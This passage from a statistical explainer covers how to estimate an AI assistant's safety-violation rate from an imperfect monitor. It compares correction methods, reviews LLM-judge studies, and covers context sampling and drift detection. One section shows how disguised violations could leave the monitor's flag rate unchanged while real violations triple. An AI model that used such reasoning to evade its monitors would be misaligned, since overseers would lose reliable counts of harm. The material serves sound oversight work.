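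| PPI++ | ±0.08 points |

Two of the three corrections are much worse than ignoring the monitor, because each adds the noise from about 100 false alarms in the sample to an estimate that depends on only 20 violations. PPI++ avoids this by giving the flags little weight, but it also gains little from them. When violations are rare, PPI++ saves a share of labels roughly equal to H × precision, which is 11% here. At the stricter threshold, where F is 0.1%, it would save about 27%.

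Which conversations reviewers label matters more than which formula the assessor uses. If reviewers read 5,000 random flagged conversations and 5,000 random unflagged ones, and the assessor weights each group by its share of all conversations, the margin of error falls to about ±0.06 points with the same number of reviews.

### What tests with language-model judges found

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. The proof assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample of the data. The paper also shows that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be when both the labels and judge's answers are yes or no.

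Their simulations used 2,000 cases, of which about 20, 100 or 200 had human labels. The judges were right on 60% to 80% of each kind of case. When the judges were right on 60%, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals. The PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than the plain PPI intervals. The lowest base rate in these simulations was 10%, 50 times the invented assistant's, so these ratios don't apply to rare violations.

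Chen and colleagues then turned to real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. They took three pairs of models with 414 to 494 votes each, used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges, and treated a random 10% of the votes as the labelled sample. The average widths of the 90% intervals for a model's win rate were:

| Method | Interval width |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 percentage points |
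| PPI | 35 to 44 percentage points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 percentage points |

An interval 96 points wide barely narrows down a rate that must lie between 0% and 100%. Even the PPI++ result is less impressive than it looks, because the 41 to 49 human votes in each labelled sample would alone give an interval no wider than about 26 points by the ordinary formula for a percentage. The judges were weak, with H − F between 0.14 and 0.46, and they seem to have added nothing useful. Leaving their answers uncorrected was even worse. In several comparisons, the uncorrected interval did not contain the true win rate in any of 1,000 random splits of the data.

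Lee and colleagues compared estimates from corrected judges with direct estimates from the same human labels. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they tested would give a more precise estimate than the labels alone, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already good enough to improve on the labels alone.

The requirement is much stricter when violations are rare. With an H of 80% and a base rate of 0.2%, Rogan–Gladen beats the same number of random human labels only if F is below about 0.1%. *Noisy but Valid* derives a similar condition for testing whether a failure rate is below a limit. The condition is that (H − F)² must exceed a certain value, which is about 5.9 for the invented monitor at launch. The monitor cannot meet this condition, because (H − F)² can never exceed 1.

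The same paper found that PPI usually detected a safe model more often than the paper's own test based on H and F, but a test given the exact values of H and F beat both. Most of the paper's experiments had far more failures than would occur in safety monitoring, and it warns that its approximations may be less accurate when failures are rare.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to recover some of the lost precision. They choose the combination of violation rate, H and F that best fits both the labelled and unlabelled data. H and F must lie within 75% intervals calculated from the labelled cases, which stops a small sample from producing implausible error rates. The mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with other methods that treat all cases alike. A version that groups cases by the judge's confidence reduced it by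 up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. The method introduces some bias, since a 75% interval will fairly often exclude the true value.

### Old labels and borrowed error rates

One important advantage of Rogan–Gladen over PPI is that it still works when violations are more or less common in the labelled set than in live traffic, provided that H and F are the same in both. For example, the invented monitor's original test set contained 500 violations, and the monitor raised 500 flags on it, 400 of them correct. Because there were as many flags as violations, PPI would leave the flag rate of 1.158% uncorrected.

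Random samples also go out of date. Suppose the assessor keeps using the launch month's sample, with its 20 violations and 116 flags, after violations have risen to the limit of 0.5%. The flag rate is now 1.395%:

| Method | Corrected rate, when the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.50% |
| PPI | 0.44% |
| PPI++ | 0.23% |

PPI++ does worst because it gives the new flags a weight of only 0.14 and otherwise repeats the old violation rate. Lee and colleagues found the same kind of bias in a simulation. When they held the true rate at 50% and varied the rate in the labelled set from 25% to 75%, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased.

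A company that labels a fresh random sample every month should use PPI++ or sample flagged and unflagged conversations separately. If it has only an older test set, or one with extra violations added, Rogan–Gladen is the better choice, though the interval will usually be wide.

Reusing H and F is risky when the system that produces the conversations has changed. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), two judges assessed answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Fiedler measured each judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and used those rates to correct both models' scores, as a company might do after replacing one model with another.

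In biology, Gemma was the better model, with 76.6% of its answers correct against 71.8% for Qwen. The judge, Mistral Large, accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Correcting Gemma's score with Qwen's error rates reduced it to 24%. The estimated difference (Gemma minus Qwen) was −33 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19, but the true difference was about +5. The interval seemed to show clearly that Qwen was better because it covered only sampling error and was calculated on the assumption that the judge had the same error rates for both models.

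PPI++ with labels for each model got the direction right but put the difference at about 15 points, and its interval of 6 to 24 points also missed the true value. Rogan–Gladen was still uninformative with Gemma's own labels. The judge's H − F on Gemma's answers was only 0.09, and the interval for Gemma's accuracy ran from 0% to 100%. Rogan–Gladen divides by H − F, so its estimate becomes very imprecise when H − F is close to zero, whereas PPI++ puts almost no weight on the judge and relies on the human labels.

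A similar failure occurred in mathematics, where the judge's H − F did not differ clearly between the models. Their accuracies were nearly identical, but the shared correction put Gemma behind by 9 points, with an interval that excluded zero. Failing to find a difference in a small sample therefore doesn't justify borrowing error rates. The same caution applies when H and F differ between user groups or languages.

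Fiedler recommends reporting H, F and H − F with their intervals, the size of the labelled set, and which model produced the answers in it. The report should also state which sources of error the interval covers.

### An ordering agent whose gate flagged nothing

All these corrections assume that the monitor's flags respond to violations. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a deployed system whose monitor's flags did not. The system takes food and drink orders over several turns of conversation. It searches a menu, fills a cart and places the order after the customer confirms. The evaluation used the version for a Singapore coffee brand, whose customers wrote in English and Mandarin.

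A language-model judge scored each conversation as pass or fail on intent, brand voice and personalization, and could add a note about a suspected bug. A separate operational gate gave the final verdict. In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate flagged none, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

In another set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a suspected-bug note on 125. Of these notes, 114 described a problem with the cart or order confirmation. The judge had no category for such problems and filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. In one scenario, a customer mentions a dairy allergy after filling the cart and asks to confirm the order anyway. The judge filed this under brand voice too, although the danger is unrelated to tone.

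The gate didn't use the judge's scores, so better categories alone wouldn't have helped. It could fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule in the code. None of the 125 notes caused the gate to fail a conversation. In an older set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the agent hadn't responded. It passed all 144 conversations in which the agent had responded and the judge had written a note about quality.

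Human reviewers identified 30 recurring defect patterns across all the batches. The judge had no category for half of them, such as failures to keep track of the cart, respect confirmation rules or handle allergies. Many of these defects are visible only when someone compares several turns. For example, if a customer asks for the price of a flat white, then asks two questions about caffeine and says "confirm my order", a reviewer has to look back three turns to see what the order was.

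The exact hit rate is much less certain than the wiring fault. Zhang and colleagues report that the gate caught 2 of 9 recurring patterns in one batch (22%, interval 6% to 55%) and 0 of 23 defects in the batch of 100 (interval 0% to 14%). These percentages can't be averaged because they use different units. A pattern that appears in 50 conversations counts once, so neither figure is a hit rate per conversation. The two batches also have overlapping conversation numbers, and the paper doesn't explain how the gate could catch two patterns in one and flag nothing in the other.

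There are two other reasons for caution. A program generated the conversations and deliberately included many difficult orders, so real customers would probably encounter a different mix of defects. Also, only one analyst reviewed the batch of 100. When two people independently checked a sample of 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. Most of the disagreements were over real defects that one of them had missed.

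### Why a silent gate can't be corrected

For the defects that reviewers found, the gate's H and F were both zero by design. The equation for the flag rate becomes

0 = 0 × base rate + 0 × (1 − base rate)

If a monitor never flags anything, its flag rate is zero at every base rate from 0% to 100%. Its hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F) are also zero, so the Rogan–Gladen formula divides zero by zero. Substituting a guess for H doesn't help, because the formula then returns a violation rate of zero for any H above zero. If F is also set above zero but below H, the formula returns a negative rate. PPI would give the correct answer, but its estimate would just be the violation rate that reviewers found in their own sample.

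The absence of flags can be informative when the assessor has good evidence that H is high. If a monitor that catches 80% of violations raises no flags in 10,000 conversations, the assessor can be 95% confident that violations occur in fewer than about 0.04% of them. The ordering agent's gate provided no evidence that H was high, and an assessor could easily have mistaken its 0% failure rate for a sign of quality.

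H should be measured on the same output that supplies the monthly count. Testing the ordering agent's judge alone might have suggested that it noticed many defects, even though none of them could reach the gate. Planted violations would have exposed the fault within a few conversations.

Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing categories and letting them trigger the gate, but they haven't tested this. The judge wrote bug notes on 57% of conversations, while the two people who checked the sample of 80 found defects in 19% and 11%, so many of the notes may be false alarms. A gate that failed every conversation with a note would need its own measurement of F before anyone could correct its count.

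## Comparing operating contexts

The hypothetical assistant's violation rate of 0.2% is an average across all its uses. Suppose it works in three contexts: answering general questions, answering health questions, and changing customers' account settings, where a violation might be giving a stranger access to someone else's account.

| Context | Conversations | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
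| General questions | 700,000 | 700 | 0.1% |
| Health questions | 200,000 | 600 | 0.3% |
| Account changes | 100,000 | 700 | 0.7% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.2% |

The assistant easily meets a 0.5% limit on its average rate, but it would fail the same limit if it were applied to account changes alone. The rate in account changes could rise to 3.7% before the average reached 0.5%.

Averages can also mislead a company that is comparing two assistants. Suppose a second assistant has violation rates of 0.12%, 0.35% and 0.8% in these contexts, all higher than the first assistant's. If 85% of its traffic is general questions, 12% is health questions and 3% is account changes, its average is about 0.17%, which is lower than the first assistant's 0.2%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. With the first assistant's mix of traffic, the second would average 0.23%, so a fair comparison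 has to apply both sets of rates to the same mix.

### Sampling small contexts

A random sample of 3,000 conversations will contain about 300 account changes, with only about two violations among them. There is a 12% chance that the sample will contain no such violations. If reviewers find two, the estimated violation rate is 0.67%, with a 95% interval from 0.08% to 2.4%. This interval includes rates far below the limit and rates almost five times the limit.

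The assessor can instead oversample the small contexts, for example by reviewing 1,000 conversations from each. The standard errors below are in percentage points:

| Context | Proportional sample | Standard error | Equal sample | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 2,100 | 0.07 | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| Health questions | 600 | 0.22 | 1,000 | 0.17 |
| Account changes | 300 | 0.48 | 1,000 | 0.26 |
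| All | 3,000 | 0.08 | 3,000 | 0.08 |

The equal sample nearly halves the error for account changes and leaves the error of the overall rate about the same. But it contains about 11 violations, or 0.37% of the sample, so the assessor has to multiply each context's rate by its share of traffic and add the results to recover the overall rate of 0.2%.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) made a similar adjustment when measuring how often language models recommend items that aren't in a given catalogue. Ravikumar deliberately included extra items that seemed to be missing from the catalogue in the hand-labelled sample, so only 64% of the sample was in the catalogue. Reweighting raised this figure to 79%.

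Even 1,000 account changes are too few to reliably tell a rate of 0.7% from a limit of 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the breach, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, reviewers would need to check about 8,700 randomly chosen changes.

Reviewing the monitor's flags may reveal a breach sooner. If the monitor catches 80% of the violations in account changes and reviewers read every flag, they will confirm about 560 violations. That is 0.56% of the context's 100,000 conversations, which is over the limit even without the missed violations. A company that already reviews its flags can therefore discover a breach by sorting them by context. It can't establish compliance this way, because the missed violations might push the rate over the limit.

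### Partial pooling

A company may have dozens of contexts if it counts each customer, language or tool separately. Estimating each context's rate from its own cases gives very noisy results, and combining all the cases hides the differences between contexts. A hierarchical model offers a compromise called partial pooling. It treats the rates as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution's mean and spread from all the data. It then pulls each context's estimate toward the mean, most strongly where there are few cases.

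Suppose the rates average 0.2% across contexts, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. In one common version of the model, partial pooling then amounts to adding one violation and 500 conversations to each context's count:

| Reviewed | Violations | Raw rate | Partially pooled rate | Chance that the true rate is above 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0.17% | 5% |
| 100 | 2 | 2.0% | 0.50% | 42% |
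| 300 | 2 | 0.67% | 0.38% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 7 | 0.7% | 0.53% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% | 1.4% | over 99% |

Two violations in 100 conversations could easily be due to chance, so the model reduces the estimate from 2% to 0.5%. Twenty violations in 1,000 conversations are much stronger evidence of the same 2% rate, so the estimate stays well above the limit.

Partial pooling can also hide a real problem. The true rate for account changes is 0.7%, but a sample with two violations in 300 gives a pooled estimate of 0.38%, which is below the limit. The assessor should therefore report the chance that each context's violation rate is above its limit, and review more conversations from any context where that chance is neither very low nor very high. If there is a reason to expect more violations in one context, the model should account for it. Account changes are the only context where the assistant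 takes actions, so pulling their rate toward that of general questions may be a mistake.

The same approach works for a monitor's discrimination and threshold. For context *j*, the model is

chance of a flag = Φ(−cⱼ + d'ⱼ × *s*)

where *s* is ½ for a violation and −½ for anything else. This is an ordinary regression with a different intercept and slope for each context, so standard statistical software can fit it. *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017) gives the code and applies it to a memory experiment with 48 people. When the tutorial calculates d' separately for each person, the values have a standard deviation of 0.44. The hierarchical model puts it at 0.42, because some of the apparent variation between people is noise. The difference is small because each person gave 300 answers. It would be larger for contexts with only a few labelled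 violations.

With enough contexts, a hierarchical model may show whether the two distributions have different widths, even when the monitor answers only yes or no. *A hierarchical signal detection model with unequal variance for binary responses* explains that the relative spread of z(H) and z(F) across many observers contains this information. The method requires the ratio of the widths to be about the same for every observer.

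### False alarms from testing many contexts

Suppose a company tests 40 operating contexts, each exactly at its limit, with a 5% risk per test of wrongly declaring a breach. It should expect two false breaches on average, and the chance of at least one is 87%.

The worst result can look alarming even when every context meets the standard. If all 40 contexts have a true violation rate of 0.2% and reviewers read 1,000 conversations from each, there is about a 50% chance that at least one context will have six or more violations. Its apparent rate would then be at least 0.6%, which is above the limit.

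The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% risk by the number of tests. The assessor then declares a breach in a context only if its p-value is below 0.125%. The p-value is the chance of finding at least this many violations if the context were exactly at its limit. The correction keeps the chance of declaring any false breach below 5%, but it misses many real breaches.

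The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of declared breaches that are false. The assessor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank *k* with *k* × 5% ÷ 40. The assessor then declares a breach for the largest p-value below its cut-off and for every smaller one. If the five smallest are 0.04%, 0.19%, 0.31%, 1.2% and 3%, and the rest are above 5%, this method gives three breaches. Bonferroni would give one, and uncorrected tests would give five.

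For a safety standard, these results are often better used to choose which contexts to examine more closely. The assessor can draw a fresh sample from each suspicious context and judge the context on the new cases alone, since the high count in the original sample may be due to chance.

Comparing every context with every other requires even more tests: eight kinds of system prompt, for example, make 28 pairs. Gupta and Tanwisuth used Tukey's adjustment, which is designed for comparing all pairs. After the adjustment, the average d' was significantly higher with answer-first prompts (2.46) than with prompts that emphasized evidence (2.25) or clarification (2.28). Most of the other pairs didn't differ significantly.

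The company should also define its contexts before it sees the results. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) warn in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* that exploratory subgroup analyses of medical tests can produce chance findings, as well as errors from arbitrary divisions between groups.

### How pooling distorts d'

Suppose another monitor has a d' of 2 in two contexts, but its c is 1 in the strict context and −1 in the lenient one. Its H is 50% and its F is 2.3% in the strict context, compared with 97.7% and 50% in the lenient one. This can happen even with one fixed cut-off, if the monitor's suspicion scores for all conversations, harmless or not, are two standard deviations higher in the lenient context.

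An assessor who combined the cases before calculating d' could get very different answers:

| Where the cases come from | Pooled H | Pooled F | Pooled d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each kind from each context | 74% | 26% | 1.28 |
| 90% of violations from the lenient context, 90% of non-violations from the strict one | 93% | 7% | 2.94 |
| 90% of violations from the strict context, 90% of non-violations from the lenient one | 55% | 45% | 0.24 |

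With an equal mix, most misses come from the strict context and most false alarms from the lenient one, so the monitor looks worse than it is in either. In the second row, most violations come from the lenient context, where the monitor flags readily, so the pooled figure overstates its ability to recognize violations. The last row reverses the mix, which makes the monitor look little better than guessing.

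Janes, Longton and Pepe illustrate two of these errors with medical tests evaluated at several centres. The pooled ROC curve was too optimistic when the proportion of patients with the disease varied between centres, and too pessimistic when it was the same at every centre. They recommend adjusting for anything that affects the test results of people without the disease.

Collecting more data won't fix the error caused by combining answers from people who require different amounts of evidence. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of two people who judge whether arguments are valid. Each has a d' of 1, but one requires much more evidence than the other before saying yes, and their combined answers give a d' of 0.76. The combined d' would stay close to 0.76 however many arguments they judged.

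Pooling can also make the humps appear to have different widths. Trippas and colleagues mixed easy cases with a d' of 3 and hard ones with a d' of 1, where all the humps were equally wide. The combined data gave a d' of 1.88 and a signal hump 1.32 times as wide as the noise hump, which corresponds to a z-ROC slope of about 0.76. They then reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants, using a hierarchical model that allowed for differences between people, problems and studies, and found no systematic difference in width. An assessor who measures a slope below 1 on mixed traffic should therefore check whether it persists within each context.

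The remedy is to calculate d' and c for each context separately, or with a hierarchical model, and only then average the results. It may also help to give each context its own cut-off. With c at zero in both contexts, the monitor in the example would have an H of 84% and an F of 16% for any mix of cases. With an equal mix, both rates are better than the pooled 74% and 26%.

### System prompts and the assistant's threshold

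Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment gives some idea of how much thresholds vary between contexts, although its detector is the AI system itself, deciding whether to refuse. They gave 13 models the same requests under 72 system prompts, made up of eight kinds, each at three levels of clarity and in three wordings.

The effects were measured with partial η², which is the variation due to a factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation.

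| Factor | Partial η² for d' | Partial η² for c |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Kind of prompt | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity of prompt | 0.014 | 0.188 |

Changing the kind of prompt affected the threshold much more than it affected discrimination. The choice of model affected both more than the prompt did.

The threshold differences are large enough to matter. At the average d' of about 2.4, an assistant with the average c for refusal-first prompts (0.30) would refuse 81% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones. With the average c for answer-first prompts (0.55), it would refuse 74% and 4%, and the number of unsafe requests it fails to refuse would rise by about 40%. Not all of these failures are violations, since the study also counts a clarifying question or a safe alternative as a non-refusal. But a company whose customers write their own system prompts should treat each kind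 of prompt as a separate context.

Small and uneven samples weaken the study. Ten models answered 850 requests under each prompt, but cost limited the three frontier models to 28 to 30. When the researchers restricted every model to the same 28 requests, only eight of them unsafe, the kind of prompt still had a larger effect on c (partial η² = 0.215) than on d' (0.060). However, the d' values changed, which is another reason not to rely on the ranking of the models.

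The analysis also assumes that the signal and noise distributions are equally wide. If they aren't, a shift in the threshold can look like a change in d'. The analysis averages the effect of each kind of prompt across all models, but d' rose in some models and fell in others, so the small average could hide larger effects in individual models.

The labels are uncertain too. Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model that was also one of the models tested, classified the responses without access to the requests. A human rater checked 105 responses, all from the frontier models, and agreed with the final labels on 72 (68.6%). Many of the disagreements were about whether an answer was safe help or ordinary compliance, which doesn't affect d' or c because neither is a refusal. But the automated labeling missed three of the 21 refusals that the rater identified and classified six safe-help answers as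 refusals.

### How the mix of cases changes H and F

H and F depend on the kinds of violations and harmless conversations the monitor receives, but not on the number of violations. Medical researchers call this dependence the spectrum effect.

In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978), Ransohoff and Feinstein investigated why many diagnostic tests had proved worthless after being introduced with optimism. One reason was that the studies evaluating them had included too narrow a range of patients, both with and without the disease, which can make a test look more accurate than it is.

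Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, give a hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection:

| Who took the test | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic | 97% | 3% | 3.8 |
| The general population | 72% | 8% | 2.0 |

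If 10% of a family doctor's patients with these symptoms have a bacterial infection, a positive result would be right 78% of the time based on the hospital figures, but only 50% of the time based on the general population figures.

The difference arises because most errors occur near the boundary between sick and healthy. The clinic patients in the example are mostly clear cases, while the general population includes many borderline ones. Simulations by Usher-Smith and colleagues show that the proportion of sick people isn't enough to predict a test's accuracy. In two populations where 20% had the disease, the hit rates were 85% and 98%, depending on how many people were near the boundary.

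The effect is common in medicine. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about one in three showed a significant association between disease prevalence and the test's error rates. Murad and colleagues later analysed 6,909 studies, comparing the quarter with the highest prevalence in each meta-analysis with the quarter with the lowest. In the high-prevalence studies, the odds of detecting a sick person were 1.47 times as high, and the odds of correctly clearing a healthy person were 0.47 times as high. If the invented monitor changed by the same ratios, its H would rise from 80% to 85% and its F from 1% to 2.1%. These are associations in medical tests, and Murad and colleagues suggest that prevalence is partly a stand-in for disease severity.

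The same thing can happen to an AI monitor. Suppose the invented monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary harmless conversations and 5.5% of harmless ones that look alarming, such as the nurse's question about lethal doses. If alarming-looking conversations make up 30% of harmless conversations in health questions but only 5% in general questions and account changes, F will be 2% in health questions and 0.75% in the other two. The average over all traffic will still be 1%.

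The hit rate can vary too. If the monitor catches 95% of blatant violations and 50% of disguised ones, its hit rate will be 80% in a context where two thirds of violations are blatant and 65% where only one third are.

### Correcting the rate in each context

An assessor who corrects every context's flag rate with the overall F of 1% would find a breach in the wrong place. Here are the results if H is 80% in every context:

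| Context | Flag rate | Corrected with F = 1% | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 0.83% | −0.22% | 0.1% |
| Health questions | 2.23% | 1.56% | 0.3% |
| Account changes | 1.30% | 0.39% | 0.7% |

Health questions appear to be at three times the limit because the monitor raises more false alarms there. Account changes appear to pass, even though they are the only context actually over the limit.

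Using each context's own F would solve this, but the assessor has to measure it first. Estimating an F of 2% to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 19,000 labelled harmless conversations from that context.

In Ravikumar's study, four language models recommended films from MovieLens, toys from Amazon and local businesses from Yelp. One of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also judged whether each recommended item existed in the catalogue, and one person labelled 201 items to check its verdicts. Claude was wrong on 2.3% of the labelled MovieLens items, 7.5% of the Yelp items and 21.8% of the Amazon items, so a single error rate would have been inaccurate for at least some of them.

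Ravikumar therefore tried correcting each catalogue separately. On Amazon, the share of missing items ranged from 49.3% to 61.0% across models before the correction and from 44.4% to 65.4% after it. On MovieLens, the corrected share was below zero for three of the four models.

Ravikumar attributes this failure to having labels for only three items that were missing from MovieLens. The judge recognized all three, which shows only that its H was probably above 37%. But judging by the published figures, the negative rates came from a shortage of labels for films that were in the catalogue. The judge wrongly rejected one of 40 such films, which gives an F of 2.5%. Three models had uncorrected rates of 0.6%, 1.2% and 2.0%, so subtracting 2.5% made them negative. Ravikumar kept the uncorrected rates as the main results and used the human labels to give a range for each catalogue. The 95% interval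 for MovieLens was 0.6% to 7.2%.

Partial pooling of H and F across contexts would make the corrections less erratic, but it relies on the contexts being similar. Fiedler's comparison of two language models showed that borrowed error rates can reverse a result.

Ravikumar suggests choosing between monitors by comparing the largest error each one makes when estimating the rate in any single context. The judge's largest error was 7.5 percentage points, on Yelp. A widely used text-matching rule was off by 14 points overall but by 28 on Amazon.

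A judge can misclassify many individual items and still estimate the rate closely. The judge was wrong on more than a fifth of the labelled Amazon items, but its estimate of the rate was only 1.3 points off because it wrongly accepted almost as many items as it wrongly rejected. That balance depends on how many items are actually missing, so the same judge's estimate could be much further off on a catalogue with fewer missing items.

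## Telling a rise in violations from a change in the monitor

Suppose the hypothetical monitor's flag rate rises from 1.16% to 1.6%, or about 4,400 extra flags a month. Users may be getting more violations out of the assistant. But the monitor may also have started to flag more readily, or harmless conversations may have started to look more alarming. Any of these would produce the same flag rate:

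| What changed | Violation rate | H | F | Flags | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (launch) | 0.2% | 80% | 1% | 11,580 | 1,600 |
| Violations became more common | 0.76% | 80% | 1% | 16,004 | 6,080 |
| The threshold loosened | 0.2% | 84% | 1.44% | 16,051 | 1,680 |
| Harmless conversations became more alarming | 0.2% | 80% | 1.44% | 15,971 | 1,600 |

In the second row, the company has 7,600 violations, well over its limit of 5,000. In the last two rows, it has the same 2,000 violations as at launch. The flag counts in these three rows differ by at most 80, which is less than the monthly count varies by chance.

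The flag rate depends on H, F and the base rate, all of which are unknown, so more flags of the same kind wouldn't show whether violations rose or the monitor changed. An assessor who applies the Rogan–Gladen correction with the launch values of H and F will get a violation rate of about 0.76% in all three cases. That estimate is right only if H and F haven't changed since launch.

Reading the flags helps show whether violations have become more common. Reviewers could read 500 randomly chosen flags in a day or two. They should find about 190 real violations if violations have become more common, and only about 50 in the other two cases.

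### A breach that leaves the flag rate unchanged

Reading the flags won't reveal every breach. Suppose users discover a way to disguise their requests, and the violations that result look no more suspicious to the monitor than ordinary conversations do. The monitor will flag about 1% of them, just as it flags 1% of harmless conversations. If there are 4,000 of these violations in a month, on top of the usual 2,000, the figures are:

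| | Launch | After the new trick |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Hits | 1,600 | 1,640 |
| False alarms | 9,980 | 9,940 |
| Flags | 11,580 | 11,580 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 27% |

Violations have tripled to 0.6% of conversations, which breaches the standard, but the expected number of flags is still 11,580, the same as at launch. Reviewers who read every flag would confirm only 40 more violations than at launch, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The expected number of flags would be the same even if there were 40,000 disguised violations.

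Almost all the disguised violations are in unflagged conversations, so a company that reviews only flagged conversations will miss the increase. In a random sample of 5,000 unflagged conversations, reviewers should now expect to find about 22 violations instead of two.

### Four kinds of drift

The assessor therefore needs to know what has drifted as well as whether the flag rate has moved. Each kind of drift has a usual sign, and a different check exposes it:

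| What drifted | Usual sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | More flags, and more of them correct | Fresh labels show more violations, with H and F unchanged |
| Threshold | H and F rise or fall together | Rescoring a fixed labelled set |
| Evidence distributions | H falls or F rises, but only on current traffic | Fresh labels disagree with the fixed set |
| Labelling rules | The measured violation rate changes, but the flag rate doesn't | Double-labelling old cases |

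The easiest check is to keep a fixed set of labelled conversations and run the current monitor on it every month. On the launch test set of 500 violations and 10,000 harmless conversations, the looser threshold in the example would raise hits from 400 to 420 and false alarms from 100 to 144. Reusing the same conversations makes this check much more sensitive. With a new set of 10,000 harmless conversations, the difference between 100 and 144 false alarms would have a margin of error of about ±31. On the fixed set, an unchanged monitor with no randomness would give the same verdicts as before, so even a few new flags would show that something had changed.

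A looser threshold only adds flags on the fixed set. If the monitor now flags some conversations it used to pass and passes others it used to flag, it is ranking the cases differently, and its discrimination may have changed as well. Language-model judges often reverse a few verdicts at random, so the assessor should run the fixed set twice at launch to see how many reversals to expect.

A fixed set can't reveal a change in the traffic. The disguised violations in the example aren't in it, so the monitor would still score 80% and 1%. The set also loses its value if engineers use it to tune the monitor.

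Fresh labels from current traffic cover those gaps. If reviewers read all the flags and find 22 violations in 5,000 random unflagged conversations, the assessor can estimate that the monitor missed about 4,350 violations and that H is now 27%, with a 95% interval of about 20% to 38%. Since the monitor still scores 80% on the fixed set, either the violations or the reviewers' standard for what counts as a violation must have changed. Fresh labels alone can't show which, and they will also omit any violations that both the monitor and the reviewers fail to recognize.

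### When the labels drift

Suppose the company rewrites its rubric so that a general outline of a weapon recipe counts as a violation. This adds 1,000 violations a month, and the monitor flags 10% of them. The measured violation rate rises from 0.2% to 0.3%, and the measured H falls from 80% to 57%. The flag rate stays the same. Apart from their size, these changes look the same as those from the disguised violations, although neither the assistant nor its users have changed.

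Double-labelling can distinguish a rise in violations from a change in the monitor. The assessor mixes old conversations with new ones, and current reviewers label them all without knowing which are old or seeing the earlier labels. Borderline old conversations work better than random ones, since 998 in 1,000 random conversations are harmless and most of those are easy to label. Reviewers will always change their minds about some borderline cases, so the assessor looks at the direction of the changes. If 57 of 300 labels change, and 45 of the changes are from harmless to violation, the reviewers have almost certainly become stricter with the assistant. A split of 30 and 27 would be ordinary inconsistency.

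This check misses mistakes that old and new reviewers share. It also provides little evidence about kinds of conversation that didn't exist when the company collected the old cases.

When a company deliberately changes its rules, it should relabel some past samples under the new rules so that the two periods are comparable. Pinterest does this periodically, according to Dobi and colleagues, and records which version of the policy, prompt and model produced each label. It also keeps the labelling model at a fixed version where the provider allows it. When the same widely viewed item is labelled a violation several days in a row, experts decide whether it shows an ambiguity in the policy, a new threat or a labelling error, since each needs a different response.

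Changing the rubric may affect the monitor less than the reviewers. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that most language-model safety judges kept the same verdict in a large majority of cases when given new contextual information, though they were more likely to change it on unfamiliar material. A company that adds a new definition to its judge's instructions should therefore test whether the verdicts on borderline cases change.

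Rewording a monitor's instructions can change its verdicts. In *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project on language models trained on old Polish texts, five language-model judges looked for prejudice in 301 passages. Between two runs, the researchers amended the criterion so that being cut off was no longer enough to make a passage "unclear". Four judges saw the amendment, and their "unclear" verdicts fell from 101 to 27. The fifth judge kept the old wording, and its count rose from 3 to 9, so the amendment probably caused the fall. An assessor can copy this design by leaving one judge on the old rules. No judge's rate of "prejudiced" verdicts changed by more than 1.7 percentage points after the amendment, but the highest rate among the five judges was 6.3 times the lowest. Replacing one judge model with another could therefore change the measured violation rate far more than rewording its instructions.

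### Label-shift estimation

Machine-learning researchers have studied the case in which only the base rate changes, which they call label shift. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a program that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. In the training data from the previous year, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. The program flags about that share of patients for several months, then 5% in January. The program hasn't changed. The task is to find the real rate of pneumonia without asking doctors to diagnose the new patients.

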